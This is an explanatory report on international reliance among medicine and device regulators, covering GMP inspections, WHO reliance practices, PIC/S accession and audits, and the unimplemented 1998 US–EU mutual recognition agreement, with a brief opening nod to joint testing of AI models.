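# How drug and device regulators rely on each other's inspections, and what AI testing would need to do the same

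## What drug and device regulators inspect, and what it means to rely on another's findings

In most countries, a specialised public regulator controls the sale of medicines and medical devices. In the United States, this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the European Union (EU), member state authorities carry out the inspections, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates some of them. These regulators evaluate products and inspect the factories that make them, including factories in other countries. Since one factory may supply dozens of countries, several regulators may have reason to inspect it in the same year. Over about fifty years, they have developed ways to use each other's inspections instead, from informal exchanges of reports to binding agreements. Governments that test advanced AI models have begun to face a similar question about when one government can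 act on a test that another ran.

### Why regulators inspect factories

A patient cannot tell by looking at a tablet whether it contains the right dose, and laboratory tests on a sample can miss defective tablets. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in a thousand were defective, the batch would hold 2,000 bad tablets, and a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about nine times in ten. The manufacturer cannot test every tablet it sells, because testing destroys them. Regulators therefore inspect how the factory works, because a well-controlled process gives some grounds for confidence in the untested tablets.

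Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules that medicine factories must follow on premises, staff, records, controls and testing. The rules require calibrated equipment, trained employees and written procedures, and an investigation whenever production departs from those procedures. The FDA calls them "current" GMP because equipment that was first-rate twenty years ago may be inadequate today. If a company breaks the rules, American law treats its drug as "adulterated" even when nothing is wrong with the drug itself. An inspection provides direct evidence about how a drug is made, but only indirect evidence about the drug.

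A quality management system is the broader set of documented processes by which an organisation controls the quality of its work. It is the main thing inspectors examine at a device maker. Devices range from syringes to pacemakers, and no single set of rules about rooms and machines would fit them all. Inspectors therefore check how the company controls its designs, chooses suppliers, handles complaints and corrects faults. The usual international standard for device makers' systems is ISO 13485. Regulators need quality management systems too. In its *Guidance on good practices for desk assessment of compliance* (2018), the World Health Organization (WHO) asks inspectorates that want to use each other's work to run quality systems based on recognised standards, which helps keep inspections consistent across inspectorates.

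### From an observation to a decision

An inspector's observations go through several steps before a government decides what to do about them. At the end of an FDA inspection, the inspector gives the company's management a Form 483, which lists conditions the inspector thinks may break the law. The list is deliberately incomplete. According to the FDA, inspectors include only what they saw during the visit and leave out anything whose significance they doubt. The company can respond with a plan of corrections. The inspector also writes a longer account, the Establishment Inspection Report.

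The agency then weighs all of this and gives the inspection one of three grades, which FDA's *Inspections Database Frequently Asked Questions* defines. "No action indicated" means that the site is acceptable. "Voluntary action indicated" means that the inspector found objectionable conditions that the agency trusts the company to fix. "Official action indicated" means that the site is unacceptable. According to FDA's *Inspection Classification Definitions*, the agency determines whether a practice breaks the law, and the grade can change during its review. The FDA may then ask for a recall, which it cannot order a drug maker to carry out, or go to court to seize the drug or make the company stop the violations.

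European authorities instead issue a GMP certificate if the factory complies. They must do so within 90 days of the inspection, under the EU procedure *The Issue and Update of GMP Certificates* (2024). Certificates and statements of non-compliance go into a shared database called EudraGMDP. According to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*, European authorities issued 2,436 certificates that year, for sites inside and outside Europe, and 17 statements of non-compliance, which bar a site's medicines from sale in the EU. A site with lesser findings can still be certified, but the company has to make corrections agreed with the inspecting authority. A foreign regulator who sees only the certificate therefore cannot tell whether inspectors found no problems or the factory passed after many corrections.

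### One factory, several inspectorates

Suppose a factory in Singapore makes one tablet for Singapore, the EU, the United States and Brazil. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority inspects it as the home regulator. The other three regulators also want evidence that the site follows GMP, both before they allow the tablet onto their markets and periodically afterwards. If none of them relies on another's findings, the factory shows much the same records to four teams.

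EFPIA's *Annual Regulatory GMP/GDP Inspection Survey 2025 Data* (2026), from the European trade federation of research-based drug companies, describes a site that Singapore's regulator and an EU member state's inspectorate both inspected in the same year, with the same scope. An earlier EFPIA survey, reported in Pharmaceutical Technology's *Trends In* (2008), found that some factories sold to over 80 markets and that one inspection could create up to 137 days of work for a site.

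The fullest estimate of the time and money spent on foreign inspections comes from industry authors in Pharmaceutical Technology Europe, using 2015 data. They assume that each inspection takes 20 person-days of the regulator's time, including preparation, travel and follow-up, and find that the company spends ten times as much time. For 486 inspections, the regulators' total is up to 9,720 person-days. The companies estimate that the inspections cost them €80 million. These are rough numbers from companies that would like fewer inspections, and nobody measured the 20 days.

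Another industry figure deserves more suspicion. An EFPIA infographic says that over 80% of foreign inspections overlap in topics with others at the same site. IFPMA's *Advancing GMP inspection reliance* (2026), a position paper from the drug industry's international federation, turns this kind of survey result into a claim that 80% of inspections at the same site lead to redundant findings and bring no added benefit to patient safety. That claim is much stronger, because two teams can cover the same topics and notice different things.

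The case against duplicate inspections holds even without the 80% figure, because inspectors are scarce. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the FDA carried out 36% fewer drug inspections in fiscal year 2023 than in 2019, partly because it lacked investigators. An inspector who spends a week at a well-run Singapore plant that a competent authority has just visited can't spend that week at a worse plant. *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020), a study by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, bases much of its argument for reliance on this point.

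Regulators still travel to inspect foreign sites themselves, and IFPMA thinks the reason is often legal and has little to do with doubts about quality. EFPIA's survey gives examples, such as internal rules that require an agency to do its own inspection at least every five years, or foreign reports whose scope is worded slightly differently from what the receiving regulator's law requires. Accountability is another reason, though industry papers tend to leave it out. If a bad medicine reaches patients, the regulator that let it in has to explain why, even if another agency did the inspection.

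### The steps from sharing to recognition

The WHO's 2021 guidance on good reliance practices gave regulators a common vocabulary for both medicines and devices. The IMDRF, the forum where device regulators coordinate their rules, draws on it in its own guide to reliance (IMDRF, 2026). We can illustrate the terms with a European inspectorate that has to decide whether to send a team to the Singapore factory.

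At the lowest level, the two authorities only share information. Singapore sends its report, and the Europeans read it. This doesn't necessarily save anyone a trip, and an article in Pharmaceutical Technology Europe criticizes inspectorates for often using such reports to prepare for their own visits. In work-sharing, the two authorities divide a task or do it together, for instance by inspecting the factory as one team, but each still makes its own decision.

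Reliance goes further, in that the European inspectorate gives significant weight to Singapore's work but stays responsible for its own decision. It can do this through a desk assessment. The manufacturer submits evidence, including a recent inspection report and a record of what it has corrected, and the inspectorate judges whether this is enough or whether it has to inspect the site itself. The WHO's 2018 guidance advises regulators to decide how many desk assessments they may do before a physical inspection becomes necessary. A desk assessment can also confirm that a site has failed, without the need for a visit.

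With recognition, the inspectorate accepts Singapore's decision in place of its own, without further assessment. This usually requires binding legal provisions and evidence that meeting Singapore's requirements is enough to meet Europe's. Recognition can be unilateral, but when it is mutual the two sides have normally signed a mutual recognition agreement (MRA), under which each accepts specified work of the other. The WHO treats recognition as a more formal kind of reliance, so the two words overlap in ordinary use.

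Mutual recognition normally requires a finding of equivalence, meaning that two regulatory systems give equally usable results even if they are not identical. Each side has to establish this about the other from documented evidence, so these agreements take a long time to set up. The National Academies describe years of cross-evaluation before partners sign.

The good reliance practices caution that, at every step, a regulator has to make sure that the product or site assessed abroad is essentially the same as the one it is considering. For a factory, this means checking the scope of the inspection, because a report on the tablet line contains little about the sterile vials made next door. The regulator also needs enough expertise of its own to understand the information it receives. The WHO recommends relying on the original assessment, but accepts that some authorities will rely on a decision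 that was itself based on reliance. The last regulator may then be several steps removed from the original inspection.

### Whose finding, and whose decision

A regulator can accept that Singapore's inspectors found altered batch records without accepting Singapore's view of what should follow. Existing agreements differ in whether regulators share findings or conclusions. Of the eleven MRAs that the National Academies compare, ten work mainly by exchanging GMP certificates, which state a conclusion. The exception is the agreement between the United States and the EU, under which regulators exchange inspection reports because the FDA does not issue certificates in practice. A regulator that receives a report can reach a different conclusion from the report's author.

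Even under an MRA, partners need not take the same enforcement action on the same report, although they expect broadly similar reactions because they have found each other equivalent. Australia and Singapore, for example, promise only to notify each other of enforcement actions within 15 days. Each partner also keeps the right, under stated conditions, to inspect a factory that the other has already inspected, under what is called a safeguard clause. Regulators therefore mostly share facts and make their own decisions, but they also rely on each other's judgment. When an inspector decides to leave a doubtful observation off a Form 483, anyone who relies on the form relies on that decision too.

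Private auditors do much of the checking of device makers. The WHO's definition of reliance allows for this, since it includes "trusted" institutions other than regulators. A private auditor has different incentives from a regulator, because the manufacturer usually chooses and pays it. It can refuse or withdraw a certificate but, unlike a regulator, it cannot seize goods or prosecute anyone. Somebody has to supervise the auditor, and if a foreign regulator does so, a government that uses the audit relies on both.

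### How the WHO decides who is fit to be relied on

Few regulators have the resources to examine every foreign authority whose work they might use. For years, they and international buyers of medicines relied instead on the label "stringent regulatory authority". It depended mainly on membership of the council in which regulators and drug companies agree technical standards for medicines, which is weak evidence of how well an authority inspects factories. From 2017, an interim definition counted only members that had joined before 23 October 2015.

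The WHO (2021) set out a replacement in its policy on "WHO-listed authorities", which it has since revised. An authority asks for assessment through its government. Assessors score it with the WHO's Global Benchmarking Tool, which has four maturity levels. To be eligible, the authority must reach at least level 3, a stable and well-functioning system, and must meet the level 4 indicators for the functions and products it wants to be listed for. A performance evaluation then examines what the authority produces and how consistently it does so. An authority cannot qualify for a function if it leaves all of that work to others. An advisory committee reviews the report, and a first listing lasts five years. The WHO can remove an authority and publishes its reasons if it does. In 2025 it estimated that two in three of its member states' regulators were still below level 3, so there is large demand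 for authorities to rely on.

Every authority that once counted as stringent has now moved to the new system, according to BioSpectrum Asia's *Australia and Indonesia achieve WHO Listed Authority status in medical products regulation*. Devices are further behind. The first interim list of device regulators (WHO, 2026), dated 1 July 2026, has twelve entries, including the FDA, the regulators of China, Brazil and Japan, Russia's health ministry, and a European network of 30 countries that counts as one entry. The WHO compiled the list from the regulators that its own product-checking programme already recognised and from the members of IMDRF's management committee, so for now a place on it again depends partly on membership. The WHO has yet to define each entry's precise scope, and the list will expire five years after the WHO publishes guidance on how it will evaluate performance.

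### The main arrangements

A WHO listing is not binding, and the user remains responsible for acting on it. Regulators have therefore built their own arrangements. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) is a non-binding network of more than 50 drug inspectorates, which assesses applicants against a common audit checklist. In 1998 the United States and the EU signed a mutual recognition agreement that covered drug inspections, but they never fully implemented it. Under a new agreement in 2017, the FDA assessed the member states' inspectorates one by one. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, regulators in several countries use the results of one audit by an approved private organisation. In the EU, a notified body designated by one member state can certify a device for the whole EU market. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a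 system for governments to accept safety test data from each other's laboratories. Most recently, government institutes have begun to test AI models jointly.

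## The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme

The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) grew out of the Pharmaceutical Inspection Convention, a 1970 treaty under which a group of European states recognised each other's inspections of medicine factories. By the early 1990s the treaty could no longer admit new countries, because under EU law only the European Commission could make such agreements with countries outside the EU, and the Commission was not a party to the treaty. In 1995 the inspectorates therefore set up PIC/S as an informal arrangement between agencies, which no government had to sign. According to PIC/S's *Introduction*, it now has 57 members in Europe, Africa, the Americas, Asia and Australasia.

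### What members promise each other

PIC/S is legally an association under Swiss law. *Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme* (2019), the version of its founding text that applied from 2020 until November 2026, makes almost all sharing of inspection reports voluntary. An authority may ask another for a report or a company's corrective action plan, and the other may refuse. If it agrees, it must leave out trade secrets, commercial and research data, and anything that could jeopardise an investigation. The receiving authority decides what to do with the report and has "no obligation to accept the conclusions". However, an authority that finds a medicine to be an imminent and serious danger to the public must tell the other members immediately.

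The members adopted a revised Scheme in Istanbul on 2 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. It puts more emphasis on reliance, creates a separate category for "Participating Organisations", and sets out more clearly who oversees the secretariat and the accounts. The Scheme is still not legally binding, according to PIC/S (2026).

PIC/S therefore supports information sharing and reliance, but not recognition. It still hopes for a single inspection per site that would satisfy every regulator. It asked members what stood in the way, and 35 replied. PIC/S's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) lists national law as the main barrier. As an informal arrangement, PIC/S cannot change national law, but it tries to give regulators reasons to trust each other's inspectors by examining every authority before it joins.

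### How an authority joins

Many candidates begin with pre-accession, an optional trial run that gives them up to two years to find the gaps between their own system and PIC/S requirements. PIC/S (2021) highly recommends it.

The application itself has two main parts, a questionnaire and an audit checklist that the authority fills in as a self-assessment. PIC/S's *Questionnaire for Competent Authorities to be used for Assessment, Reassessment and Self-Evaluation* (2022) covers the authority's powers and practices. One question is whether inspectors decide for themselves what to check, use a memory aid or must work through a list. Another is whether the authority can act on inspection findings alone or must first show that a product is defective. The applicant attaches its legislation, quality manual, training programme, inspection statistics and the names of its inspectors. If several agencies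 share the work, they must apply together and state who does what.

PIC/S's *Guidelines for Accession to the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme* (2025) set out the rest of the procedure. The secretariat returns incomplete applications and collects a fee, which was 24,000 Swiss francs in 2025. Once the file is complete and the applicant has paid, a six-year time limit begins. The PIC/S Committee, on which every member has a seat, appoints an official from a member authority as rapporteur to lead the assessment. The rapporteur and one or more co-rapporteurs read the documents, ask for whatever is missing and report to a compliance sub-committee.

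If the documents are good enough, the applicant invites an audit team and pays for its travel. The team meets the managers and inspectors, reviews the quality management system and checks whether staff follow the procedures in the file. It then accompanies the applicant's inspectors on observed inspections of two or more factories, to judge the inspectors rather than the factories. At a closing meeting, the team explains where it interprets the GMP rules differently from the applicant and asks for corrections with deadlines.

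In its report, the team recommends acceptance or rejection and lists the corrections it expects. The Committee can require the applicant to address the concerns before a second visit, order a second visit before it decides, let the process continue subject to a second visit, or let it continue without one. Every member must consent to admission, in a session closed to applicants and guests. If the Committee refuses an applicant, it explains its reasons at a hearing and may encourage the applicant to try again.

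An application that is still open after six years should fail, unless the Committee agrees by consensus to an exception. The applicant can ask to pause this period for up to 12 months, for instance while a new law is being introduced. An applicant that merges with another agency or loses most of its inspectors has to start again. New members continue to report on their corrective actions after they join.

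If two PIC/S members have assessed an applicant authority under another programme in the past five years, the Committee may use their reports and waive its own visit. PIC/S then relies on others' audits of inspectorates, much as inspectorates rely on others' inspections of factories. Bulgaria had a shortened assessment that drew on a 2017 audit under the EU's Joint Audit Programme. The pandemic delayed the remaining on-site work, and a team visited jointly with the EMA and Canada in February 2023, more than five years after the first audit.

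### What the auditors check

The checklist that PIC/S (2022) gives to applicants and auditors comes from Health Canada's *Mutual Recognition Agreement Evaluation Guide of Good Manufacturing Practices Compliance Programs*. Citeline's *PIC/S Interprets Checklist For Auditing Drug GMP Inspectorates* reports that the EU and Canada use the same list for their own assessments. An authority that wants to satisfy all three can therefore prepare one set of answers. The list has 11 components and 78 numbered indicators, one of which is empty because PIC/S merged it with the next. Auditors assess an authority by reviewing documents, visiting the inspectorate, visiting its laboratory, or observing an inspection.

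| Component | Indicators | Ranking | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation and conflicts of interest | 23 | Critical (legislation); very important (conflicts) | Documents, inspectorate, laboratory |
| 2. Appointment and conduct of inspectors | 2 | Very important | Documents |
| 3. GMP standards | 2 | Critical | Documents |
| 4. Number, qualifications and training of inspectors | 6 | Very important | Documents, inspectorate |
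| 5. Inspection procedures | 18 | Critical (conduct of inspections); very important (planning, reports, follow-up); important (data storage) | Documents, inspectorate, observed inspection |
| 6. Performance standards | Covered under 11 | Very important | Covered under 11 |
| 7. Enforcement | 6 | Critical (handling of violations); important (appeals) | Documents, inspectorate |
| 8. Alerts about dangerous products | 2 | Critical (procedures); important (performance standards) | Documents, inspectorate |
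| 9. Laboratories | 6 | Critical (access); very important (procedures and methods) | Documents, laboratory |
| 10. Market surveillance and complaints | 6 | Critical (complaints); very important (sampling) | Documents, inspectorate, laboratory |
| 11. Quality management system | 7 | Critical | Documents, inspectorate, laboratory |

The ranking distinguishes less between indicators than it seems to. According to the PIC/S (2020) interpretation guide for auditors, 48 indicators belong to critical groups, 26 to very important groups and only 4 to important groups. Each indicator takes the rank of its group, and 21 of the 48 critical indicators concern legislation. Whether the law lets inspectors enter a private home where someone may be making medicines illegally therefore ranks as high as whether inspectors examine the riskiest steps of a manufacturing process. The checklist also sets no pass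 mark, so the audit team and the Committee have to judge how much each gap matters.

An auditor can check some indicators entirely from documents. Indicator 4 requires that inspectors have the legal authority to enter a medicine factory at any reasonable time, which the auditor can confirm by reading the statute. Indicator 43 requires that a procedure for conducting inspections exists and that inspectors follow it. The auditor can read the procedure but has to accompany inspectors on an inspection to see whether they follow it.

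Documents are least useful for assessing indicator 47, which concerns the depth of an inspection. The auditor watches whether inspectors pursue serious problems and pass quickly over trivial ones. An inspection report cannot show this because it describes what the inspector found and omits any problems the inspector walked past. Documents are similarly limited for indicator 39, which concerns whether observations are factual and based on a correct reading of the law. Under the guide, auditors should note when the inspector spots something, what questions the inspector asks, and the discussion with the company's staff.

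Observation is used for 13 of the 78 indicators, and for seven it is the only method on the checklist. For two of those seven, the overall verdict on a site and the format and timing of reports, the guide lets auditors read recent reports instead. Auditors can assess the other five only by watching an inspection in a factory. These include the two on factual observations and depth. The other three are whether inspectors examine critical manufacturing steps, whether they check the evidence that equipment and processes work reliably, and whether they change their plan in response to what they find. These five indicators come closest to what another regulator needs to know before it relies on an inspection, because good laws and procedures are of little use if the inspector misses the problem.

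Observed inspections have limits. Inspectors know that someone is watching, and the applicant and the team leader plan the visit together. Two or three inspections are also a small sample of a large inspectorate's work. The auditors partly make up for this by pulling past reports at random, checking that a colleague or supervisor reviews findings before the company gets them, and looking for a backlog of overdue inspections, which can mean the authority has too few inspectors.

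### Jordan's application, 2021 to 2026

Jordan's regulator closed its pre-accession on 31 December 2020 and applied for membership on 20 January 2021. In September 2021 PIC/S appointed an audit team with a Danish rapporteur, a Hungarian co-rapporteur and a third member from Brazil. The team reviewed the documents but put off its visit until Jordan's official medicines laboratory was accredited. One of the critical indicators is that a regulator's laboratories meet a recognised standard.

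The team visited in April 2025, more than four years after the application, and recommended that PIC/S accept Jordan. The Committee agreed unanimously at its meeting in Hong Kong on 3–4 November 2025, and Jordan became the 57th member on 1 January 2026. Jordan had used about four years and nine months of the six years allowed, and most of that time passed before any auditor watched an inspection.

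Saudi Arabia joined faster. It applied in February 2020, was visited in March 2023 and was a member by July of that year. Its rapporteur did not report on the paper review until November 2022, so here too reviewing the documents took far longer than the visit.

### Keeping members alike

PIC/S maintains a common GMP guide because membership would mean little if inspectors applied different rules. It keeps the guide equivalent to the EU's, and revisions often take effect on the same day in both. The latest, on the samples that manufacturers must keep from each batch, did so on 24 September 2026. PIC/S invites members outside Europe to copy such changes into their own rules, but they don't have to adopt the guide itself. PIC/S also accepts an equivalent, so an authority like the FDA can be a member while enforcing its own national GMP regulations.

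Inspectors who share the same rules can still apply them differently. The revised rules on sterile medicines came into force in August 2023, and in October 2026 PIC/S, the EMA and the WHO were still issuing a joint document on how to interpret the most important changes. To help inspectors apply the rules in the same way, PIC/S runs an online academy and an annual seminar, which in 2023 brought 129 inspectors from 46 authorities to Bangkok. In its joint visits programme, inspectors from three countries form a group, watch an inspection in each country, and compare how they work and how they read the rules. This lets them see how foreign colleagues inspect a factory, which is hard to learn from documents.

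Inspectorates also change after they join. Experienced people leave, budgets shrink and governments reorganise agencies. PIC/S has therefore reassessed its members periodically since 2000, using the same checklist and procedure as for applicants. It treats audits under the EU's programme as equivalent and sometimes combines its own visits with Canada's, so that one team's work can serve several purposes. A reassessment usually takes several years from the decision to start to the final report.

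The FDA has been through both accession and reassessment. It applied in September 2005, and a team from seven other members, led by Britain's regulator, assessed it. It joined in January 2011, more than five years after applying, even though it is one of the best-resourced drug regulators in the world. For its reassessment, PIC/S appointed a Canadian rapporteur and team members from Denmark and Norway, and combined the visit with a European Commission audit under the EU's mutual recognition agreement with the United States. The visit was planned for October 2023 and then moved to April 2024, when the FDA had been a member for 13 years. Kathleen Sinninger, an FDA official, has chaired PIC/S since January 2026, after being elected unanimously (PIC/S, 2025).

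### China's application

China's drug regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), has moved towards PIC/S slowly. PIC/S (2015) reported that its leadership met the NMPA's predecessor in Geneva in May 2015. The NMPA applied for pre-accession in September 2021 and finished it in 2023. According to the rapporteur's account in DIA Global Forum's *Meeting Highlights*, a point raised at the end of that process was that the NMPA would need to have national, provincial and other authorities on board when it applied for membership, because they all take part in enforcing GMP in China.

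The NMPA submitted its membership application on 22 September 2023 and completed it on 3 November. A few days later in Bangkok, the Committee granted China applicant status, with the NMPA representing all the Chinese authorities involved. It appointed Jacques Morénas of the French medicines agency to lead the audit team. Morénas had been rapporteur for the pre-accession, and he chaired PIC/S in 2024 and 2025. PIC/S (2023) named no other team members when it announced the application.

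Three years later, China was still an applicant. PIC/S's 2026 announcements through mid-November contain nothing about a visit or a decision. Jordan waited more than four years for its visit, so this isn't unusually slow. The six-year limit, counted from the completed application, would run out in November 2029 if there were no pause.

Meanwhile, the NMPA has been doing things that an auditor would look for. Indicator 78 is an annual management review of the quality system, and the NMPA's commissioner presided over one on 30 June 2026, according to The Pharma Letter's *NMPA reviews QMS for regulation of vaccine and drug GMP compliance* (2026). He found the system suitable, adequate and effective. This is the regulator's opinion of itself, so it shows little more than that the review took place. Chinese researchers are also studying the scheme's standards. *Key elements and theoretical logic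 of application of PIC/S standards* (2025), written by researchers at a pharmaceutical university and two official centres in Shanghai, examines how the standards could improve Chinese drug inspections. An applicant may therefore change its practice years before anyone votes on its application.

China's admission is politically awkward because it needs the consent of every member, including the FDA and Taiwan's regulator, which appears in PIC/S documents as "Chinese Taipei". The application has probably got this far partly because membership commits regulators to so little. If China joins, the FDA can still inspect any Chinese factory it wants to, and the NMPA can still withhold any report. It probably also helps that both sides want drug factories to follow GMP, and that auditors can judge an inspector's work without learning much that a government would want to hide.

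Russia's authorities applied jointly in December 2020, but PIC/S froze the application in 2022 at the stage where auditors had to travel. The official reason is the security and travel restrictions that followed from the war in Ukraine, and the application will stay frozen until conditions allow a visit. PIC/S describes itself as non-political, and it did not need a political reason here, because auditors cannot complete the assessment without visiting a Russian factory. The Russian and Chinese applications suggest that rival states can start a technical assessment and complete much of the paperwork, but it is still unclear whether China's can end in a unanimous vote.

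### Whether peers fail peers

One objection is that regulators will be too polite to fail each other. If an official audits an applicant this year, that applicant's inspectors may later help audit the official's own agency. PIC/S also gains from growth, because it wants its members' inspections to be usable everywhere and its income comes mainly from membership fees.

The record for 2023 contains no finding that an applicant's inspectors were inadequate. Armenia came closest to a rejection. Its Scientific Center of Drug and Medical Technologies Expertise applied in September 2017 and had to update its documents as the country's legislation changed. Six years later, in November 2023, the Committee decided to tell the Center to work on a new application jointly with the other Armenian authorities responsible for GMP, because the country divides that work among several bodies.

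Applicants have usually been admitted after a team visits. Bulgaria and Saudi Arabia had their visits in February and March 2023, and the Committee invited both to join in May. Jordan's visit also led to admission. PIC/S may be lenient, or it may stop weak candidates earlier, in the paper review and pre-accession. Jordan's long wait for its laboratory supports the second explanation. Kazakhstan's case may support it too, since the country finished pre-accession in 2017 and did not apply for membership until March 2025. Comparing the audit reports with the decisions would help settle the question, but the reports go to the applicant and the sub-committee, and the members vote behind closed doors. The public evidence shows that PIC/S is willing to make applicants wait for years, but not whether it would reject one over the quality of its inspections.

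Reassessment is a harder test than admission, because failing a colleague who already sits on the Committee is more embarrassing than delaying a newcomer. Of the six reassessments under way in 2023, only Taiwan's reached the visit that year, and its regulator passed in 2024. Indonesia's had been due in 2020. South Africa's had been postponed several times since 2019, partly because of the pandemic and partly at its regulator's request, and still had no visit date at the end of 2023. South Africa remained a full member throughout. This does not show that its inspectors had become worse, but other members had no fresh check on them, and the regulator faced no visible consequence for a delay it had partly requested.

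The rules on expulsion also favour sitting members. Under the 2019 text, the Committee could suspend an authority that no longer met the requirements and give it time to fix the problems. If it didn't fix them, the Committee could expel it only with the consent of all the other members. Any one of them could therefore block the expulsion, just as any member could block the admission of a good candidate.

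A lenient decision does limited harm inside PIC/S, because a regulator that doubts a fellow member can inspect the factory itself. The harm is greater when other programmes reuse the result. The EU, Canada and PIC/S use one checklist, combine visits and accept some of each other's audits, which saves a good deal of travel. If one of those teams is too lenient, the others may never send auditors who would catch the mistake.

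## The 1998 US–EU agreement on drug inspections that was never fully implemented

PIC/S members are free to disregard each other's reports. In 1998 the United States and the European Community (the part of the EU that could then sign trade agreements) went further, agreeing that each side would routinely accept the other's drug inspections once it was satisfied that the other's inspectorates were equivalent to its own. The FDA had three years to assess 15 member states. Routine acceptance never began, and FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) describes the drug annex as "never fully implemented".

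### From regulators' talks to a trade agreement

The idea began with regulators. The FDA already had agreements on drug inspections with Switzerland, Sweden and Canada when it began discussing one with the European Commission's industry directorate in 1988. The FDA was short of inspectors. According to its *Mutual Recognition of Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practice Inspection Reports* (1998), the regulation that put the agreement into American law, the agency carried out one inspection in 1997 for every $60 million of European drug exports to the United States, less than half the 1994 rate.

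In 1993 the European Community began seeking to open foreign markets through mutual recognition agreements with its main trading partners. Sharon Smith Holston, an FDA deputy commissioner, told Congress in *Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)* (1998) that the Community's trade directorate then took over the talks. Its mandate included medicines, so the industry directorate lost the authority to make a separate deal with the FDA. The trade directorate's long-term aim was for products approved under European rules to enter partner countries without further scrutiny, and vice versa. The FDA had the narrower aim of getting inspection reports it could use.

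The Commerce Department and the Office of the US Trade Representative coordinated the talks for the United States, and a 1997 law required the FDA to support such agreements. Drug inspections were covered in one of six annexes, with others covering medical devices, telecommunications equipment and recreational boats. Holston said the FDA had controlled its own annex throughout, though she acknowledged that European negotiators had at times assumed that trade took priority. The FDA also obtained a written understanding that it, rather than the Trade Representative, would cast the US vote on any matter within its legal authority.

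The three-year transition period was the FDA's main safeguard. Early drafts of the agreement had no transition period, and the FDA called the acceptance of one a key to moving the negotiations ahead. The two sides signed the agreement in London on 18 May 1998, and the transition period began on 1 December.

### What the annex required

Under the annex, two regulatory systems were equivalent if they were "sufficiently comparable to assure that the process of inspection and the ensuing inspection reports" gave enough information to show whether a factory met each side's legal requirements. This tests whether the reports are usable. But the FDA described a stricter test when it replied to comments on the draft regulation, saying it would check whether a foreign system gave at least as much assurance of public health as its own.

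The annex listed 27 criteria in seven groups:

| Subject | Criteria | What assessors had to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority and structures | 8 | A legal mandate; power to issue binding GMP rules; power to inspect, copy documents and take samples; ability to enforce rules and remove products from the market; substantive GMP requirements; accountability; an inventory of products and manufacturers; a system for keeping reports and samples |
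| Professional standards | 1 | Mechanisms to ensure them and to avoid conflicts of interest |
| Administration | 3 | Qualifications and training; quality assurance; enough staff and resources |
| Conduct of inspections | 3 | Preparation; depth, competence and duration of the visit; reporting and follow-up |
| Enforcement | 1 | Action that corrects violations, prevents new ones and removes offending products |
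| Surveillance | 5 | Sampling; recall monitoring; defect reports; routine inspections; checks on changes to approved manufacturing processes |
| Inspections before a drug's approval | 6 | Joint training and inspections; review of records beforehand; ability to check that data are authentic, that development research is sound, that the site matches the application, and that equipment and test methods work |

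An authority also had to show a consistent pattern of performance against these criteria. The annex did not specify how long the pattern had to last or how to measure it. Unlike the PIC/S checklist, the list included no assessment methods or ranking.

At the end of the transition, a Joint Sectoral Committee would agree on a list of equivalent authorities. The FDA and the Community had one vote each, so either could keep an authority off the list. Either could also have one removed, because a contested authority lost its status if the two sides didn't agree within 30 days. The list could be limited to certain products or types of inspection, and an authority left off it could apply again later. Meanwhile, the FDA would accept reports from inspections that such an authority carried out jointly with a listed one, an arrangement one critic called "piggy back equivalence".

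Under the agreement, the importing side would "normally endorse" inspection reports from listed authorities. The FDA said it expected to accept most findings but could still reach its own conclusion. If a report looked inadequate or a product proved defective, the FDA could ask for clarification, then request a reinspection, and finally inspect the factory itself. A safeguard clause let either side hold products at the border. American exporters would also benefit, because European importers would no longer have to retest American batches with the right certificate.

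### What the GAO found in 1999

Nearly three months into the transition, the FDA had no comprehensive plan for assessing European regulators. GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a February letter to Congress, reported that the plan was due by about July 1998 under the FDA's own timetable, but staff did not start on it until January 1999. FDA officials said they had been busy writing the regulation and had not wanted to seem to prejudge the public consultation on it. The GAO pointed out that the second reason conflicted with the timetable, which scheduled the plan months before the final regulation.

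By August the FDA had described its own system under each criterion, as a benchmark, and asked the member states for the same information about theirs. The plan was for its teams to read each country's laws and procedures, visit to see whether practice matched them, and then judge the inspectors' work in the countries whose systems looked equivalent. If they found a serious deficiency, they would stop the assessment until the country had corrected it.

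According to the GAO's August letter, also titled *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), the FDA still had not decided how to apply the criteria. FDA officials acknowledged that they had not yet identified which features of the American system a European one needed to have. The teams would work this out on the first few countries and record their decisions for use on the rest. The FDA would leave final judgments until the end so that every country got the same treatment. This was a reasonable way to begin something new, but it meant a member state could not know in advance what it had to prove.

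The FDA put the cost at about $10 million, including about 125 staff-years of work over four years, with 105 for the transition and 20 for the first year of operation. The transition would take about seven staff-years per member state. The FDA had received no extra money for this work. The Europeans had much less to do because they had only one agency to assess.

### Public Citizen's objections

The American consumer group Public Citizen (2000) raised its concerns at an FDA public meeting in December 1999 and set them out in a letter the following April. It thought the criteria were so vague that a finding of equivalence would be meaningless for public health. One criterion was "authority to make inspections". Many if not all European regulators had that authority, but Public Citizen wanted to know whether they used it. It asked for figures on how many inspections an authority carried out,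 what share of factories it reached and how long its inspectors stayed, and it wanted to know whether similar violations brought similar penalties.

The annex did also require consistent performance, and it listed routine inspections among its criteria. The FDA had said in 1998 that equivalence had to exist in practice as well as on paper, and it had agreed with a suggestion to collect statistics on the length and frequency of inspections. But nobody had set a threshold, so two FDA teams could have looked at the same inspectorate and disagreed about whether it was equivalent. The GAO had the same concern.

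Public Citizen's other complaints were about secrecy. The Joint Sectoral Committee would meet in private. FDA officials said at the public meeting that they would publish a finding of equivalence, with reasons, after the decision. If an authority fell short, they would tell the country concerned but not the American public. The FDA's procedure for food was more open, with a preliminary finding and public comment before any final decision.

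The FDA had already given its main answers. Holston had promised to release the complete record behind each determination. In the 1998 regulation, the FDA promised public meetings and a docket open to comments at any time, and warned that it might refuse to recognise a regulator too opaque to hold accountable. None of this would have given the public a draft finding to comment on before the vote.

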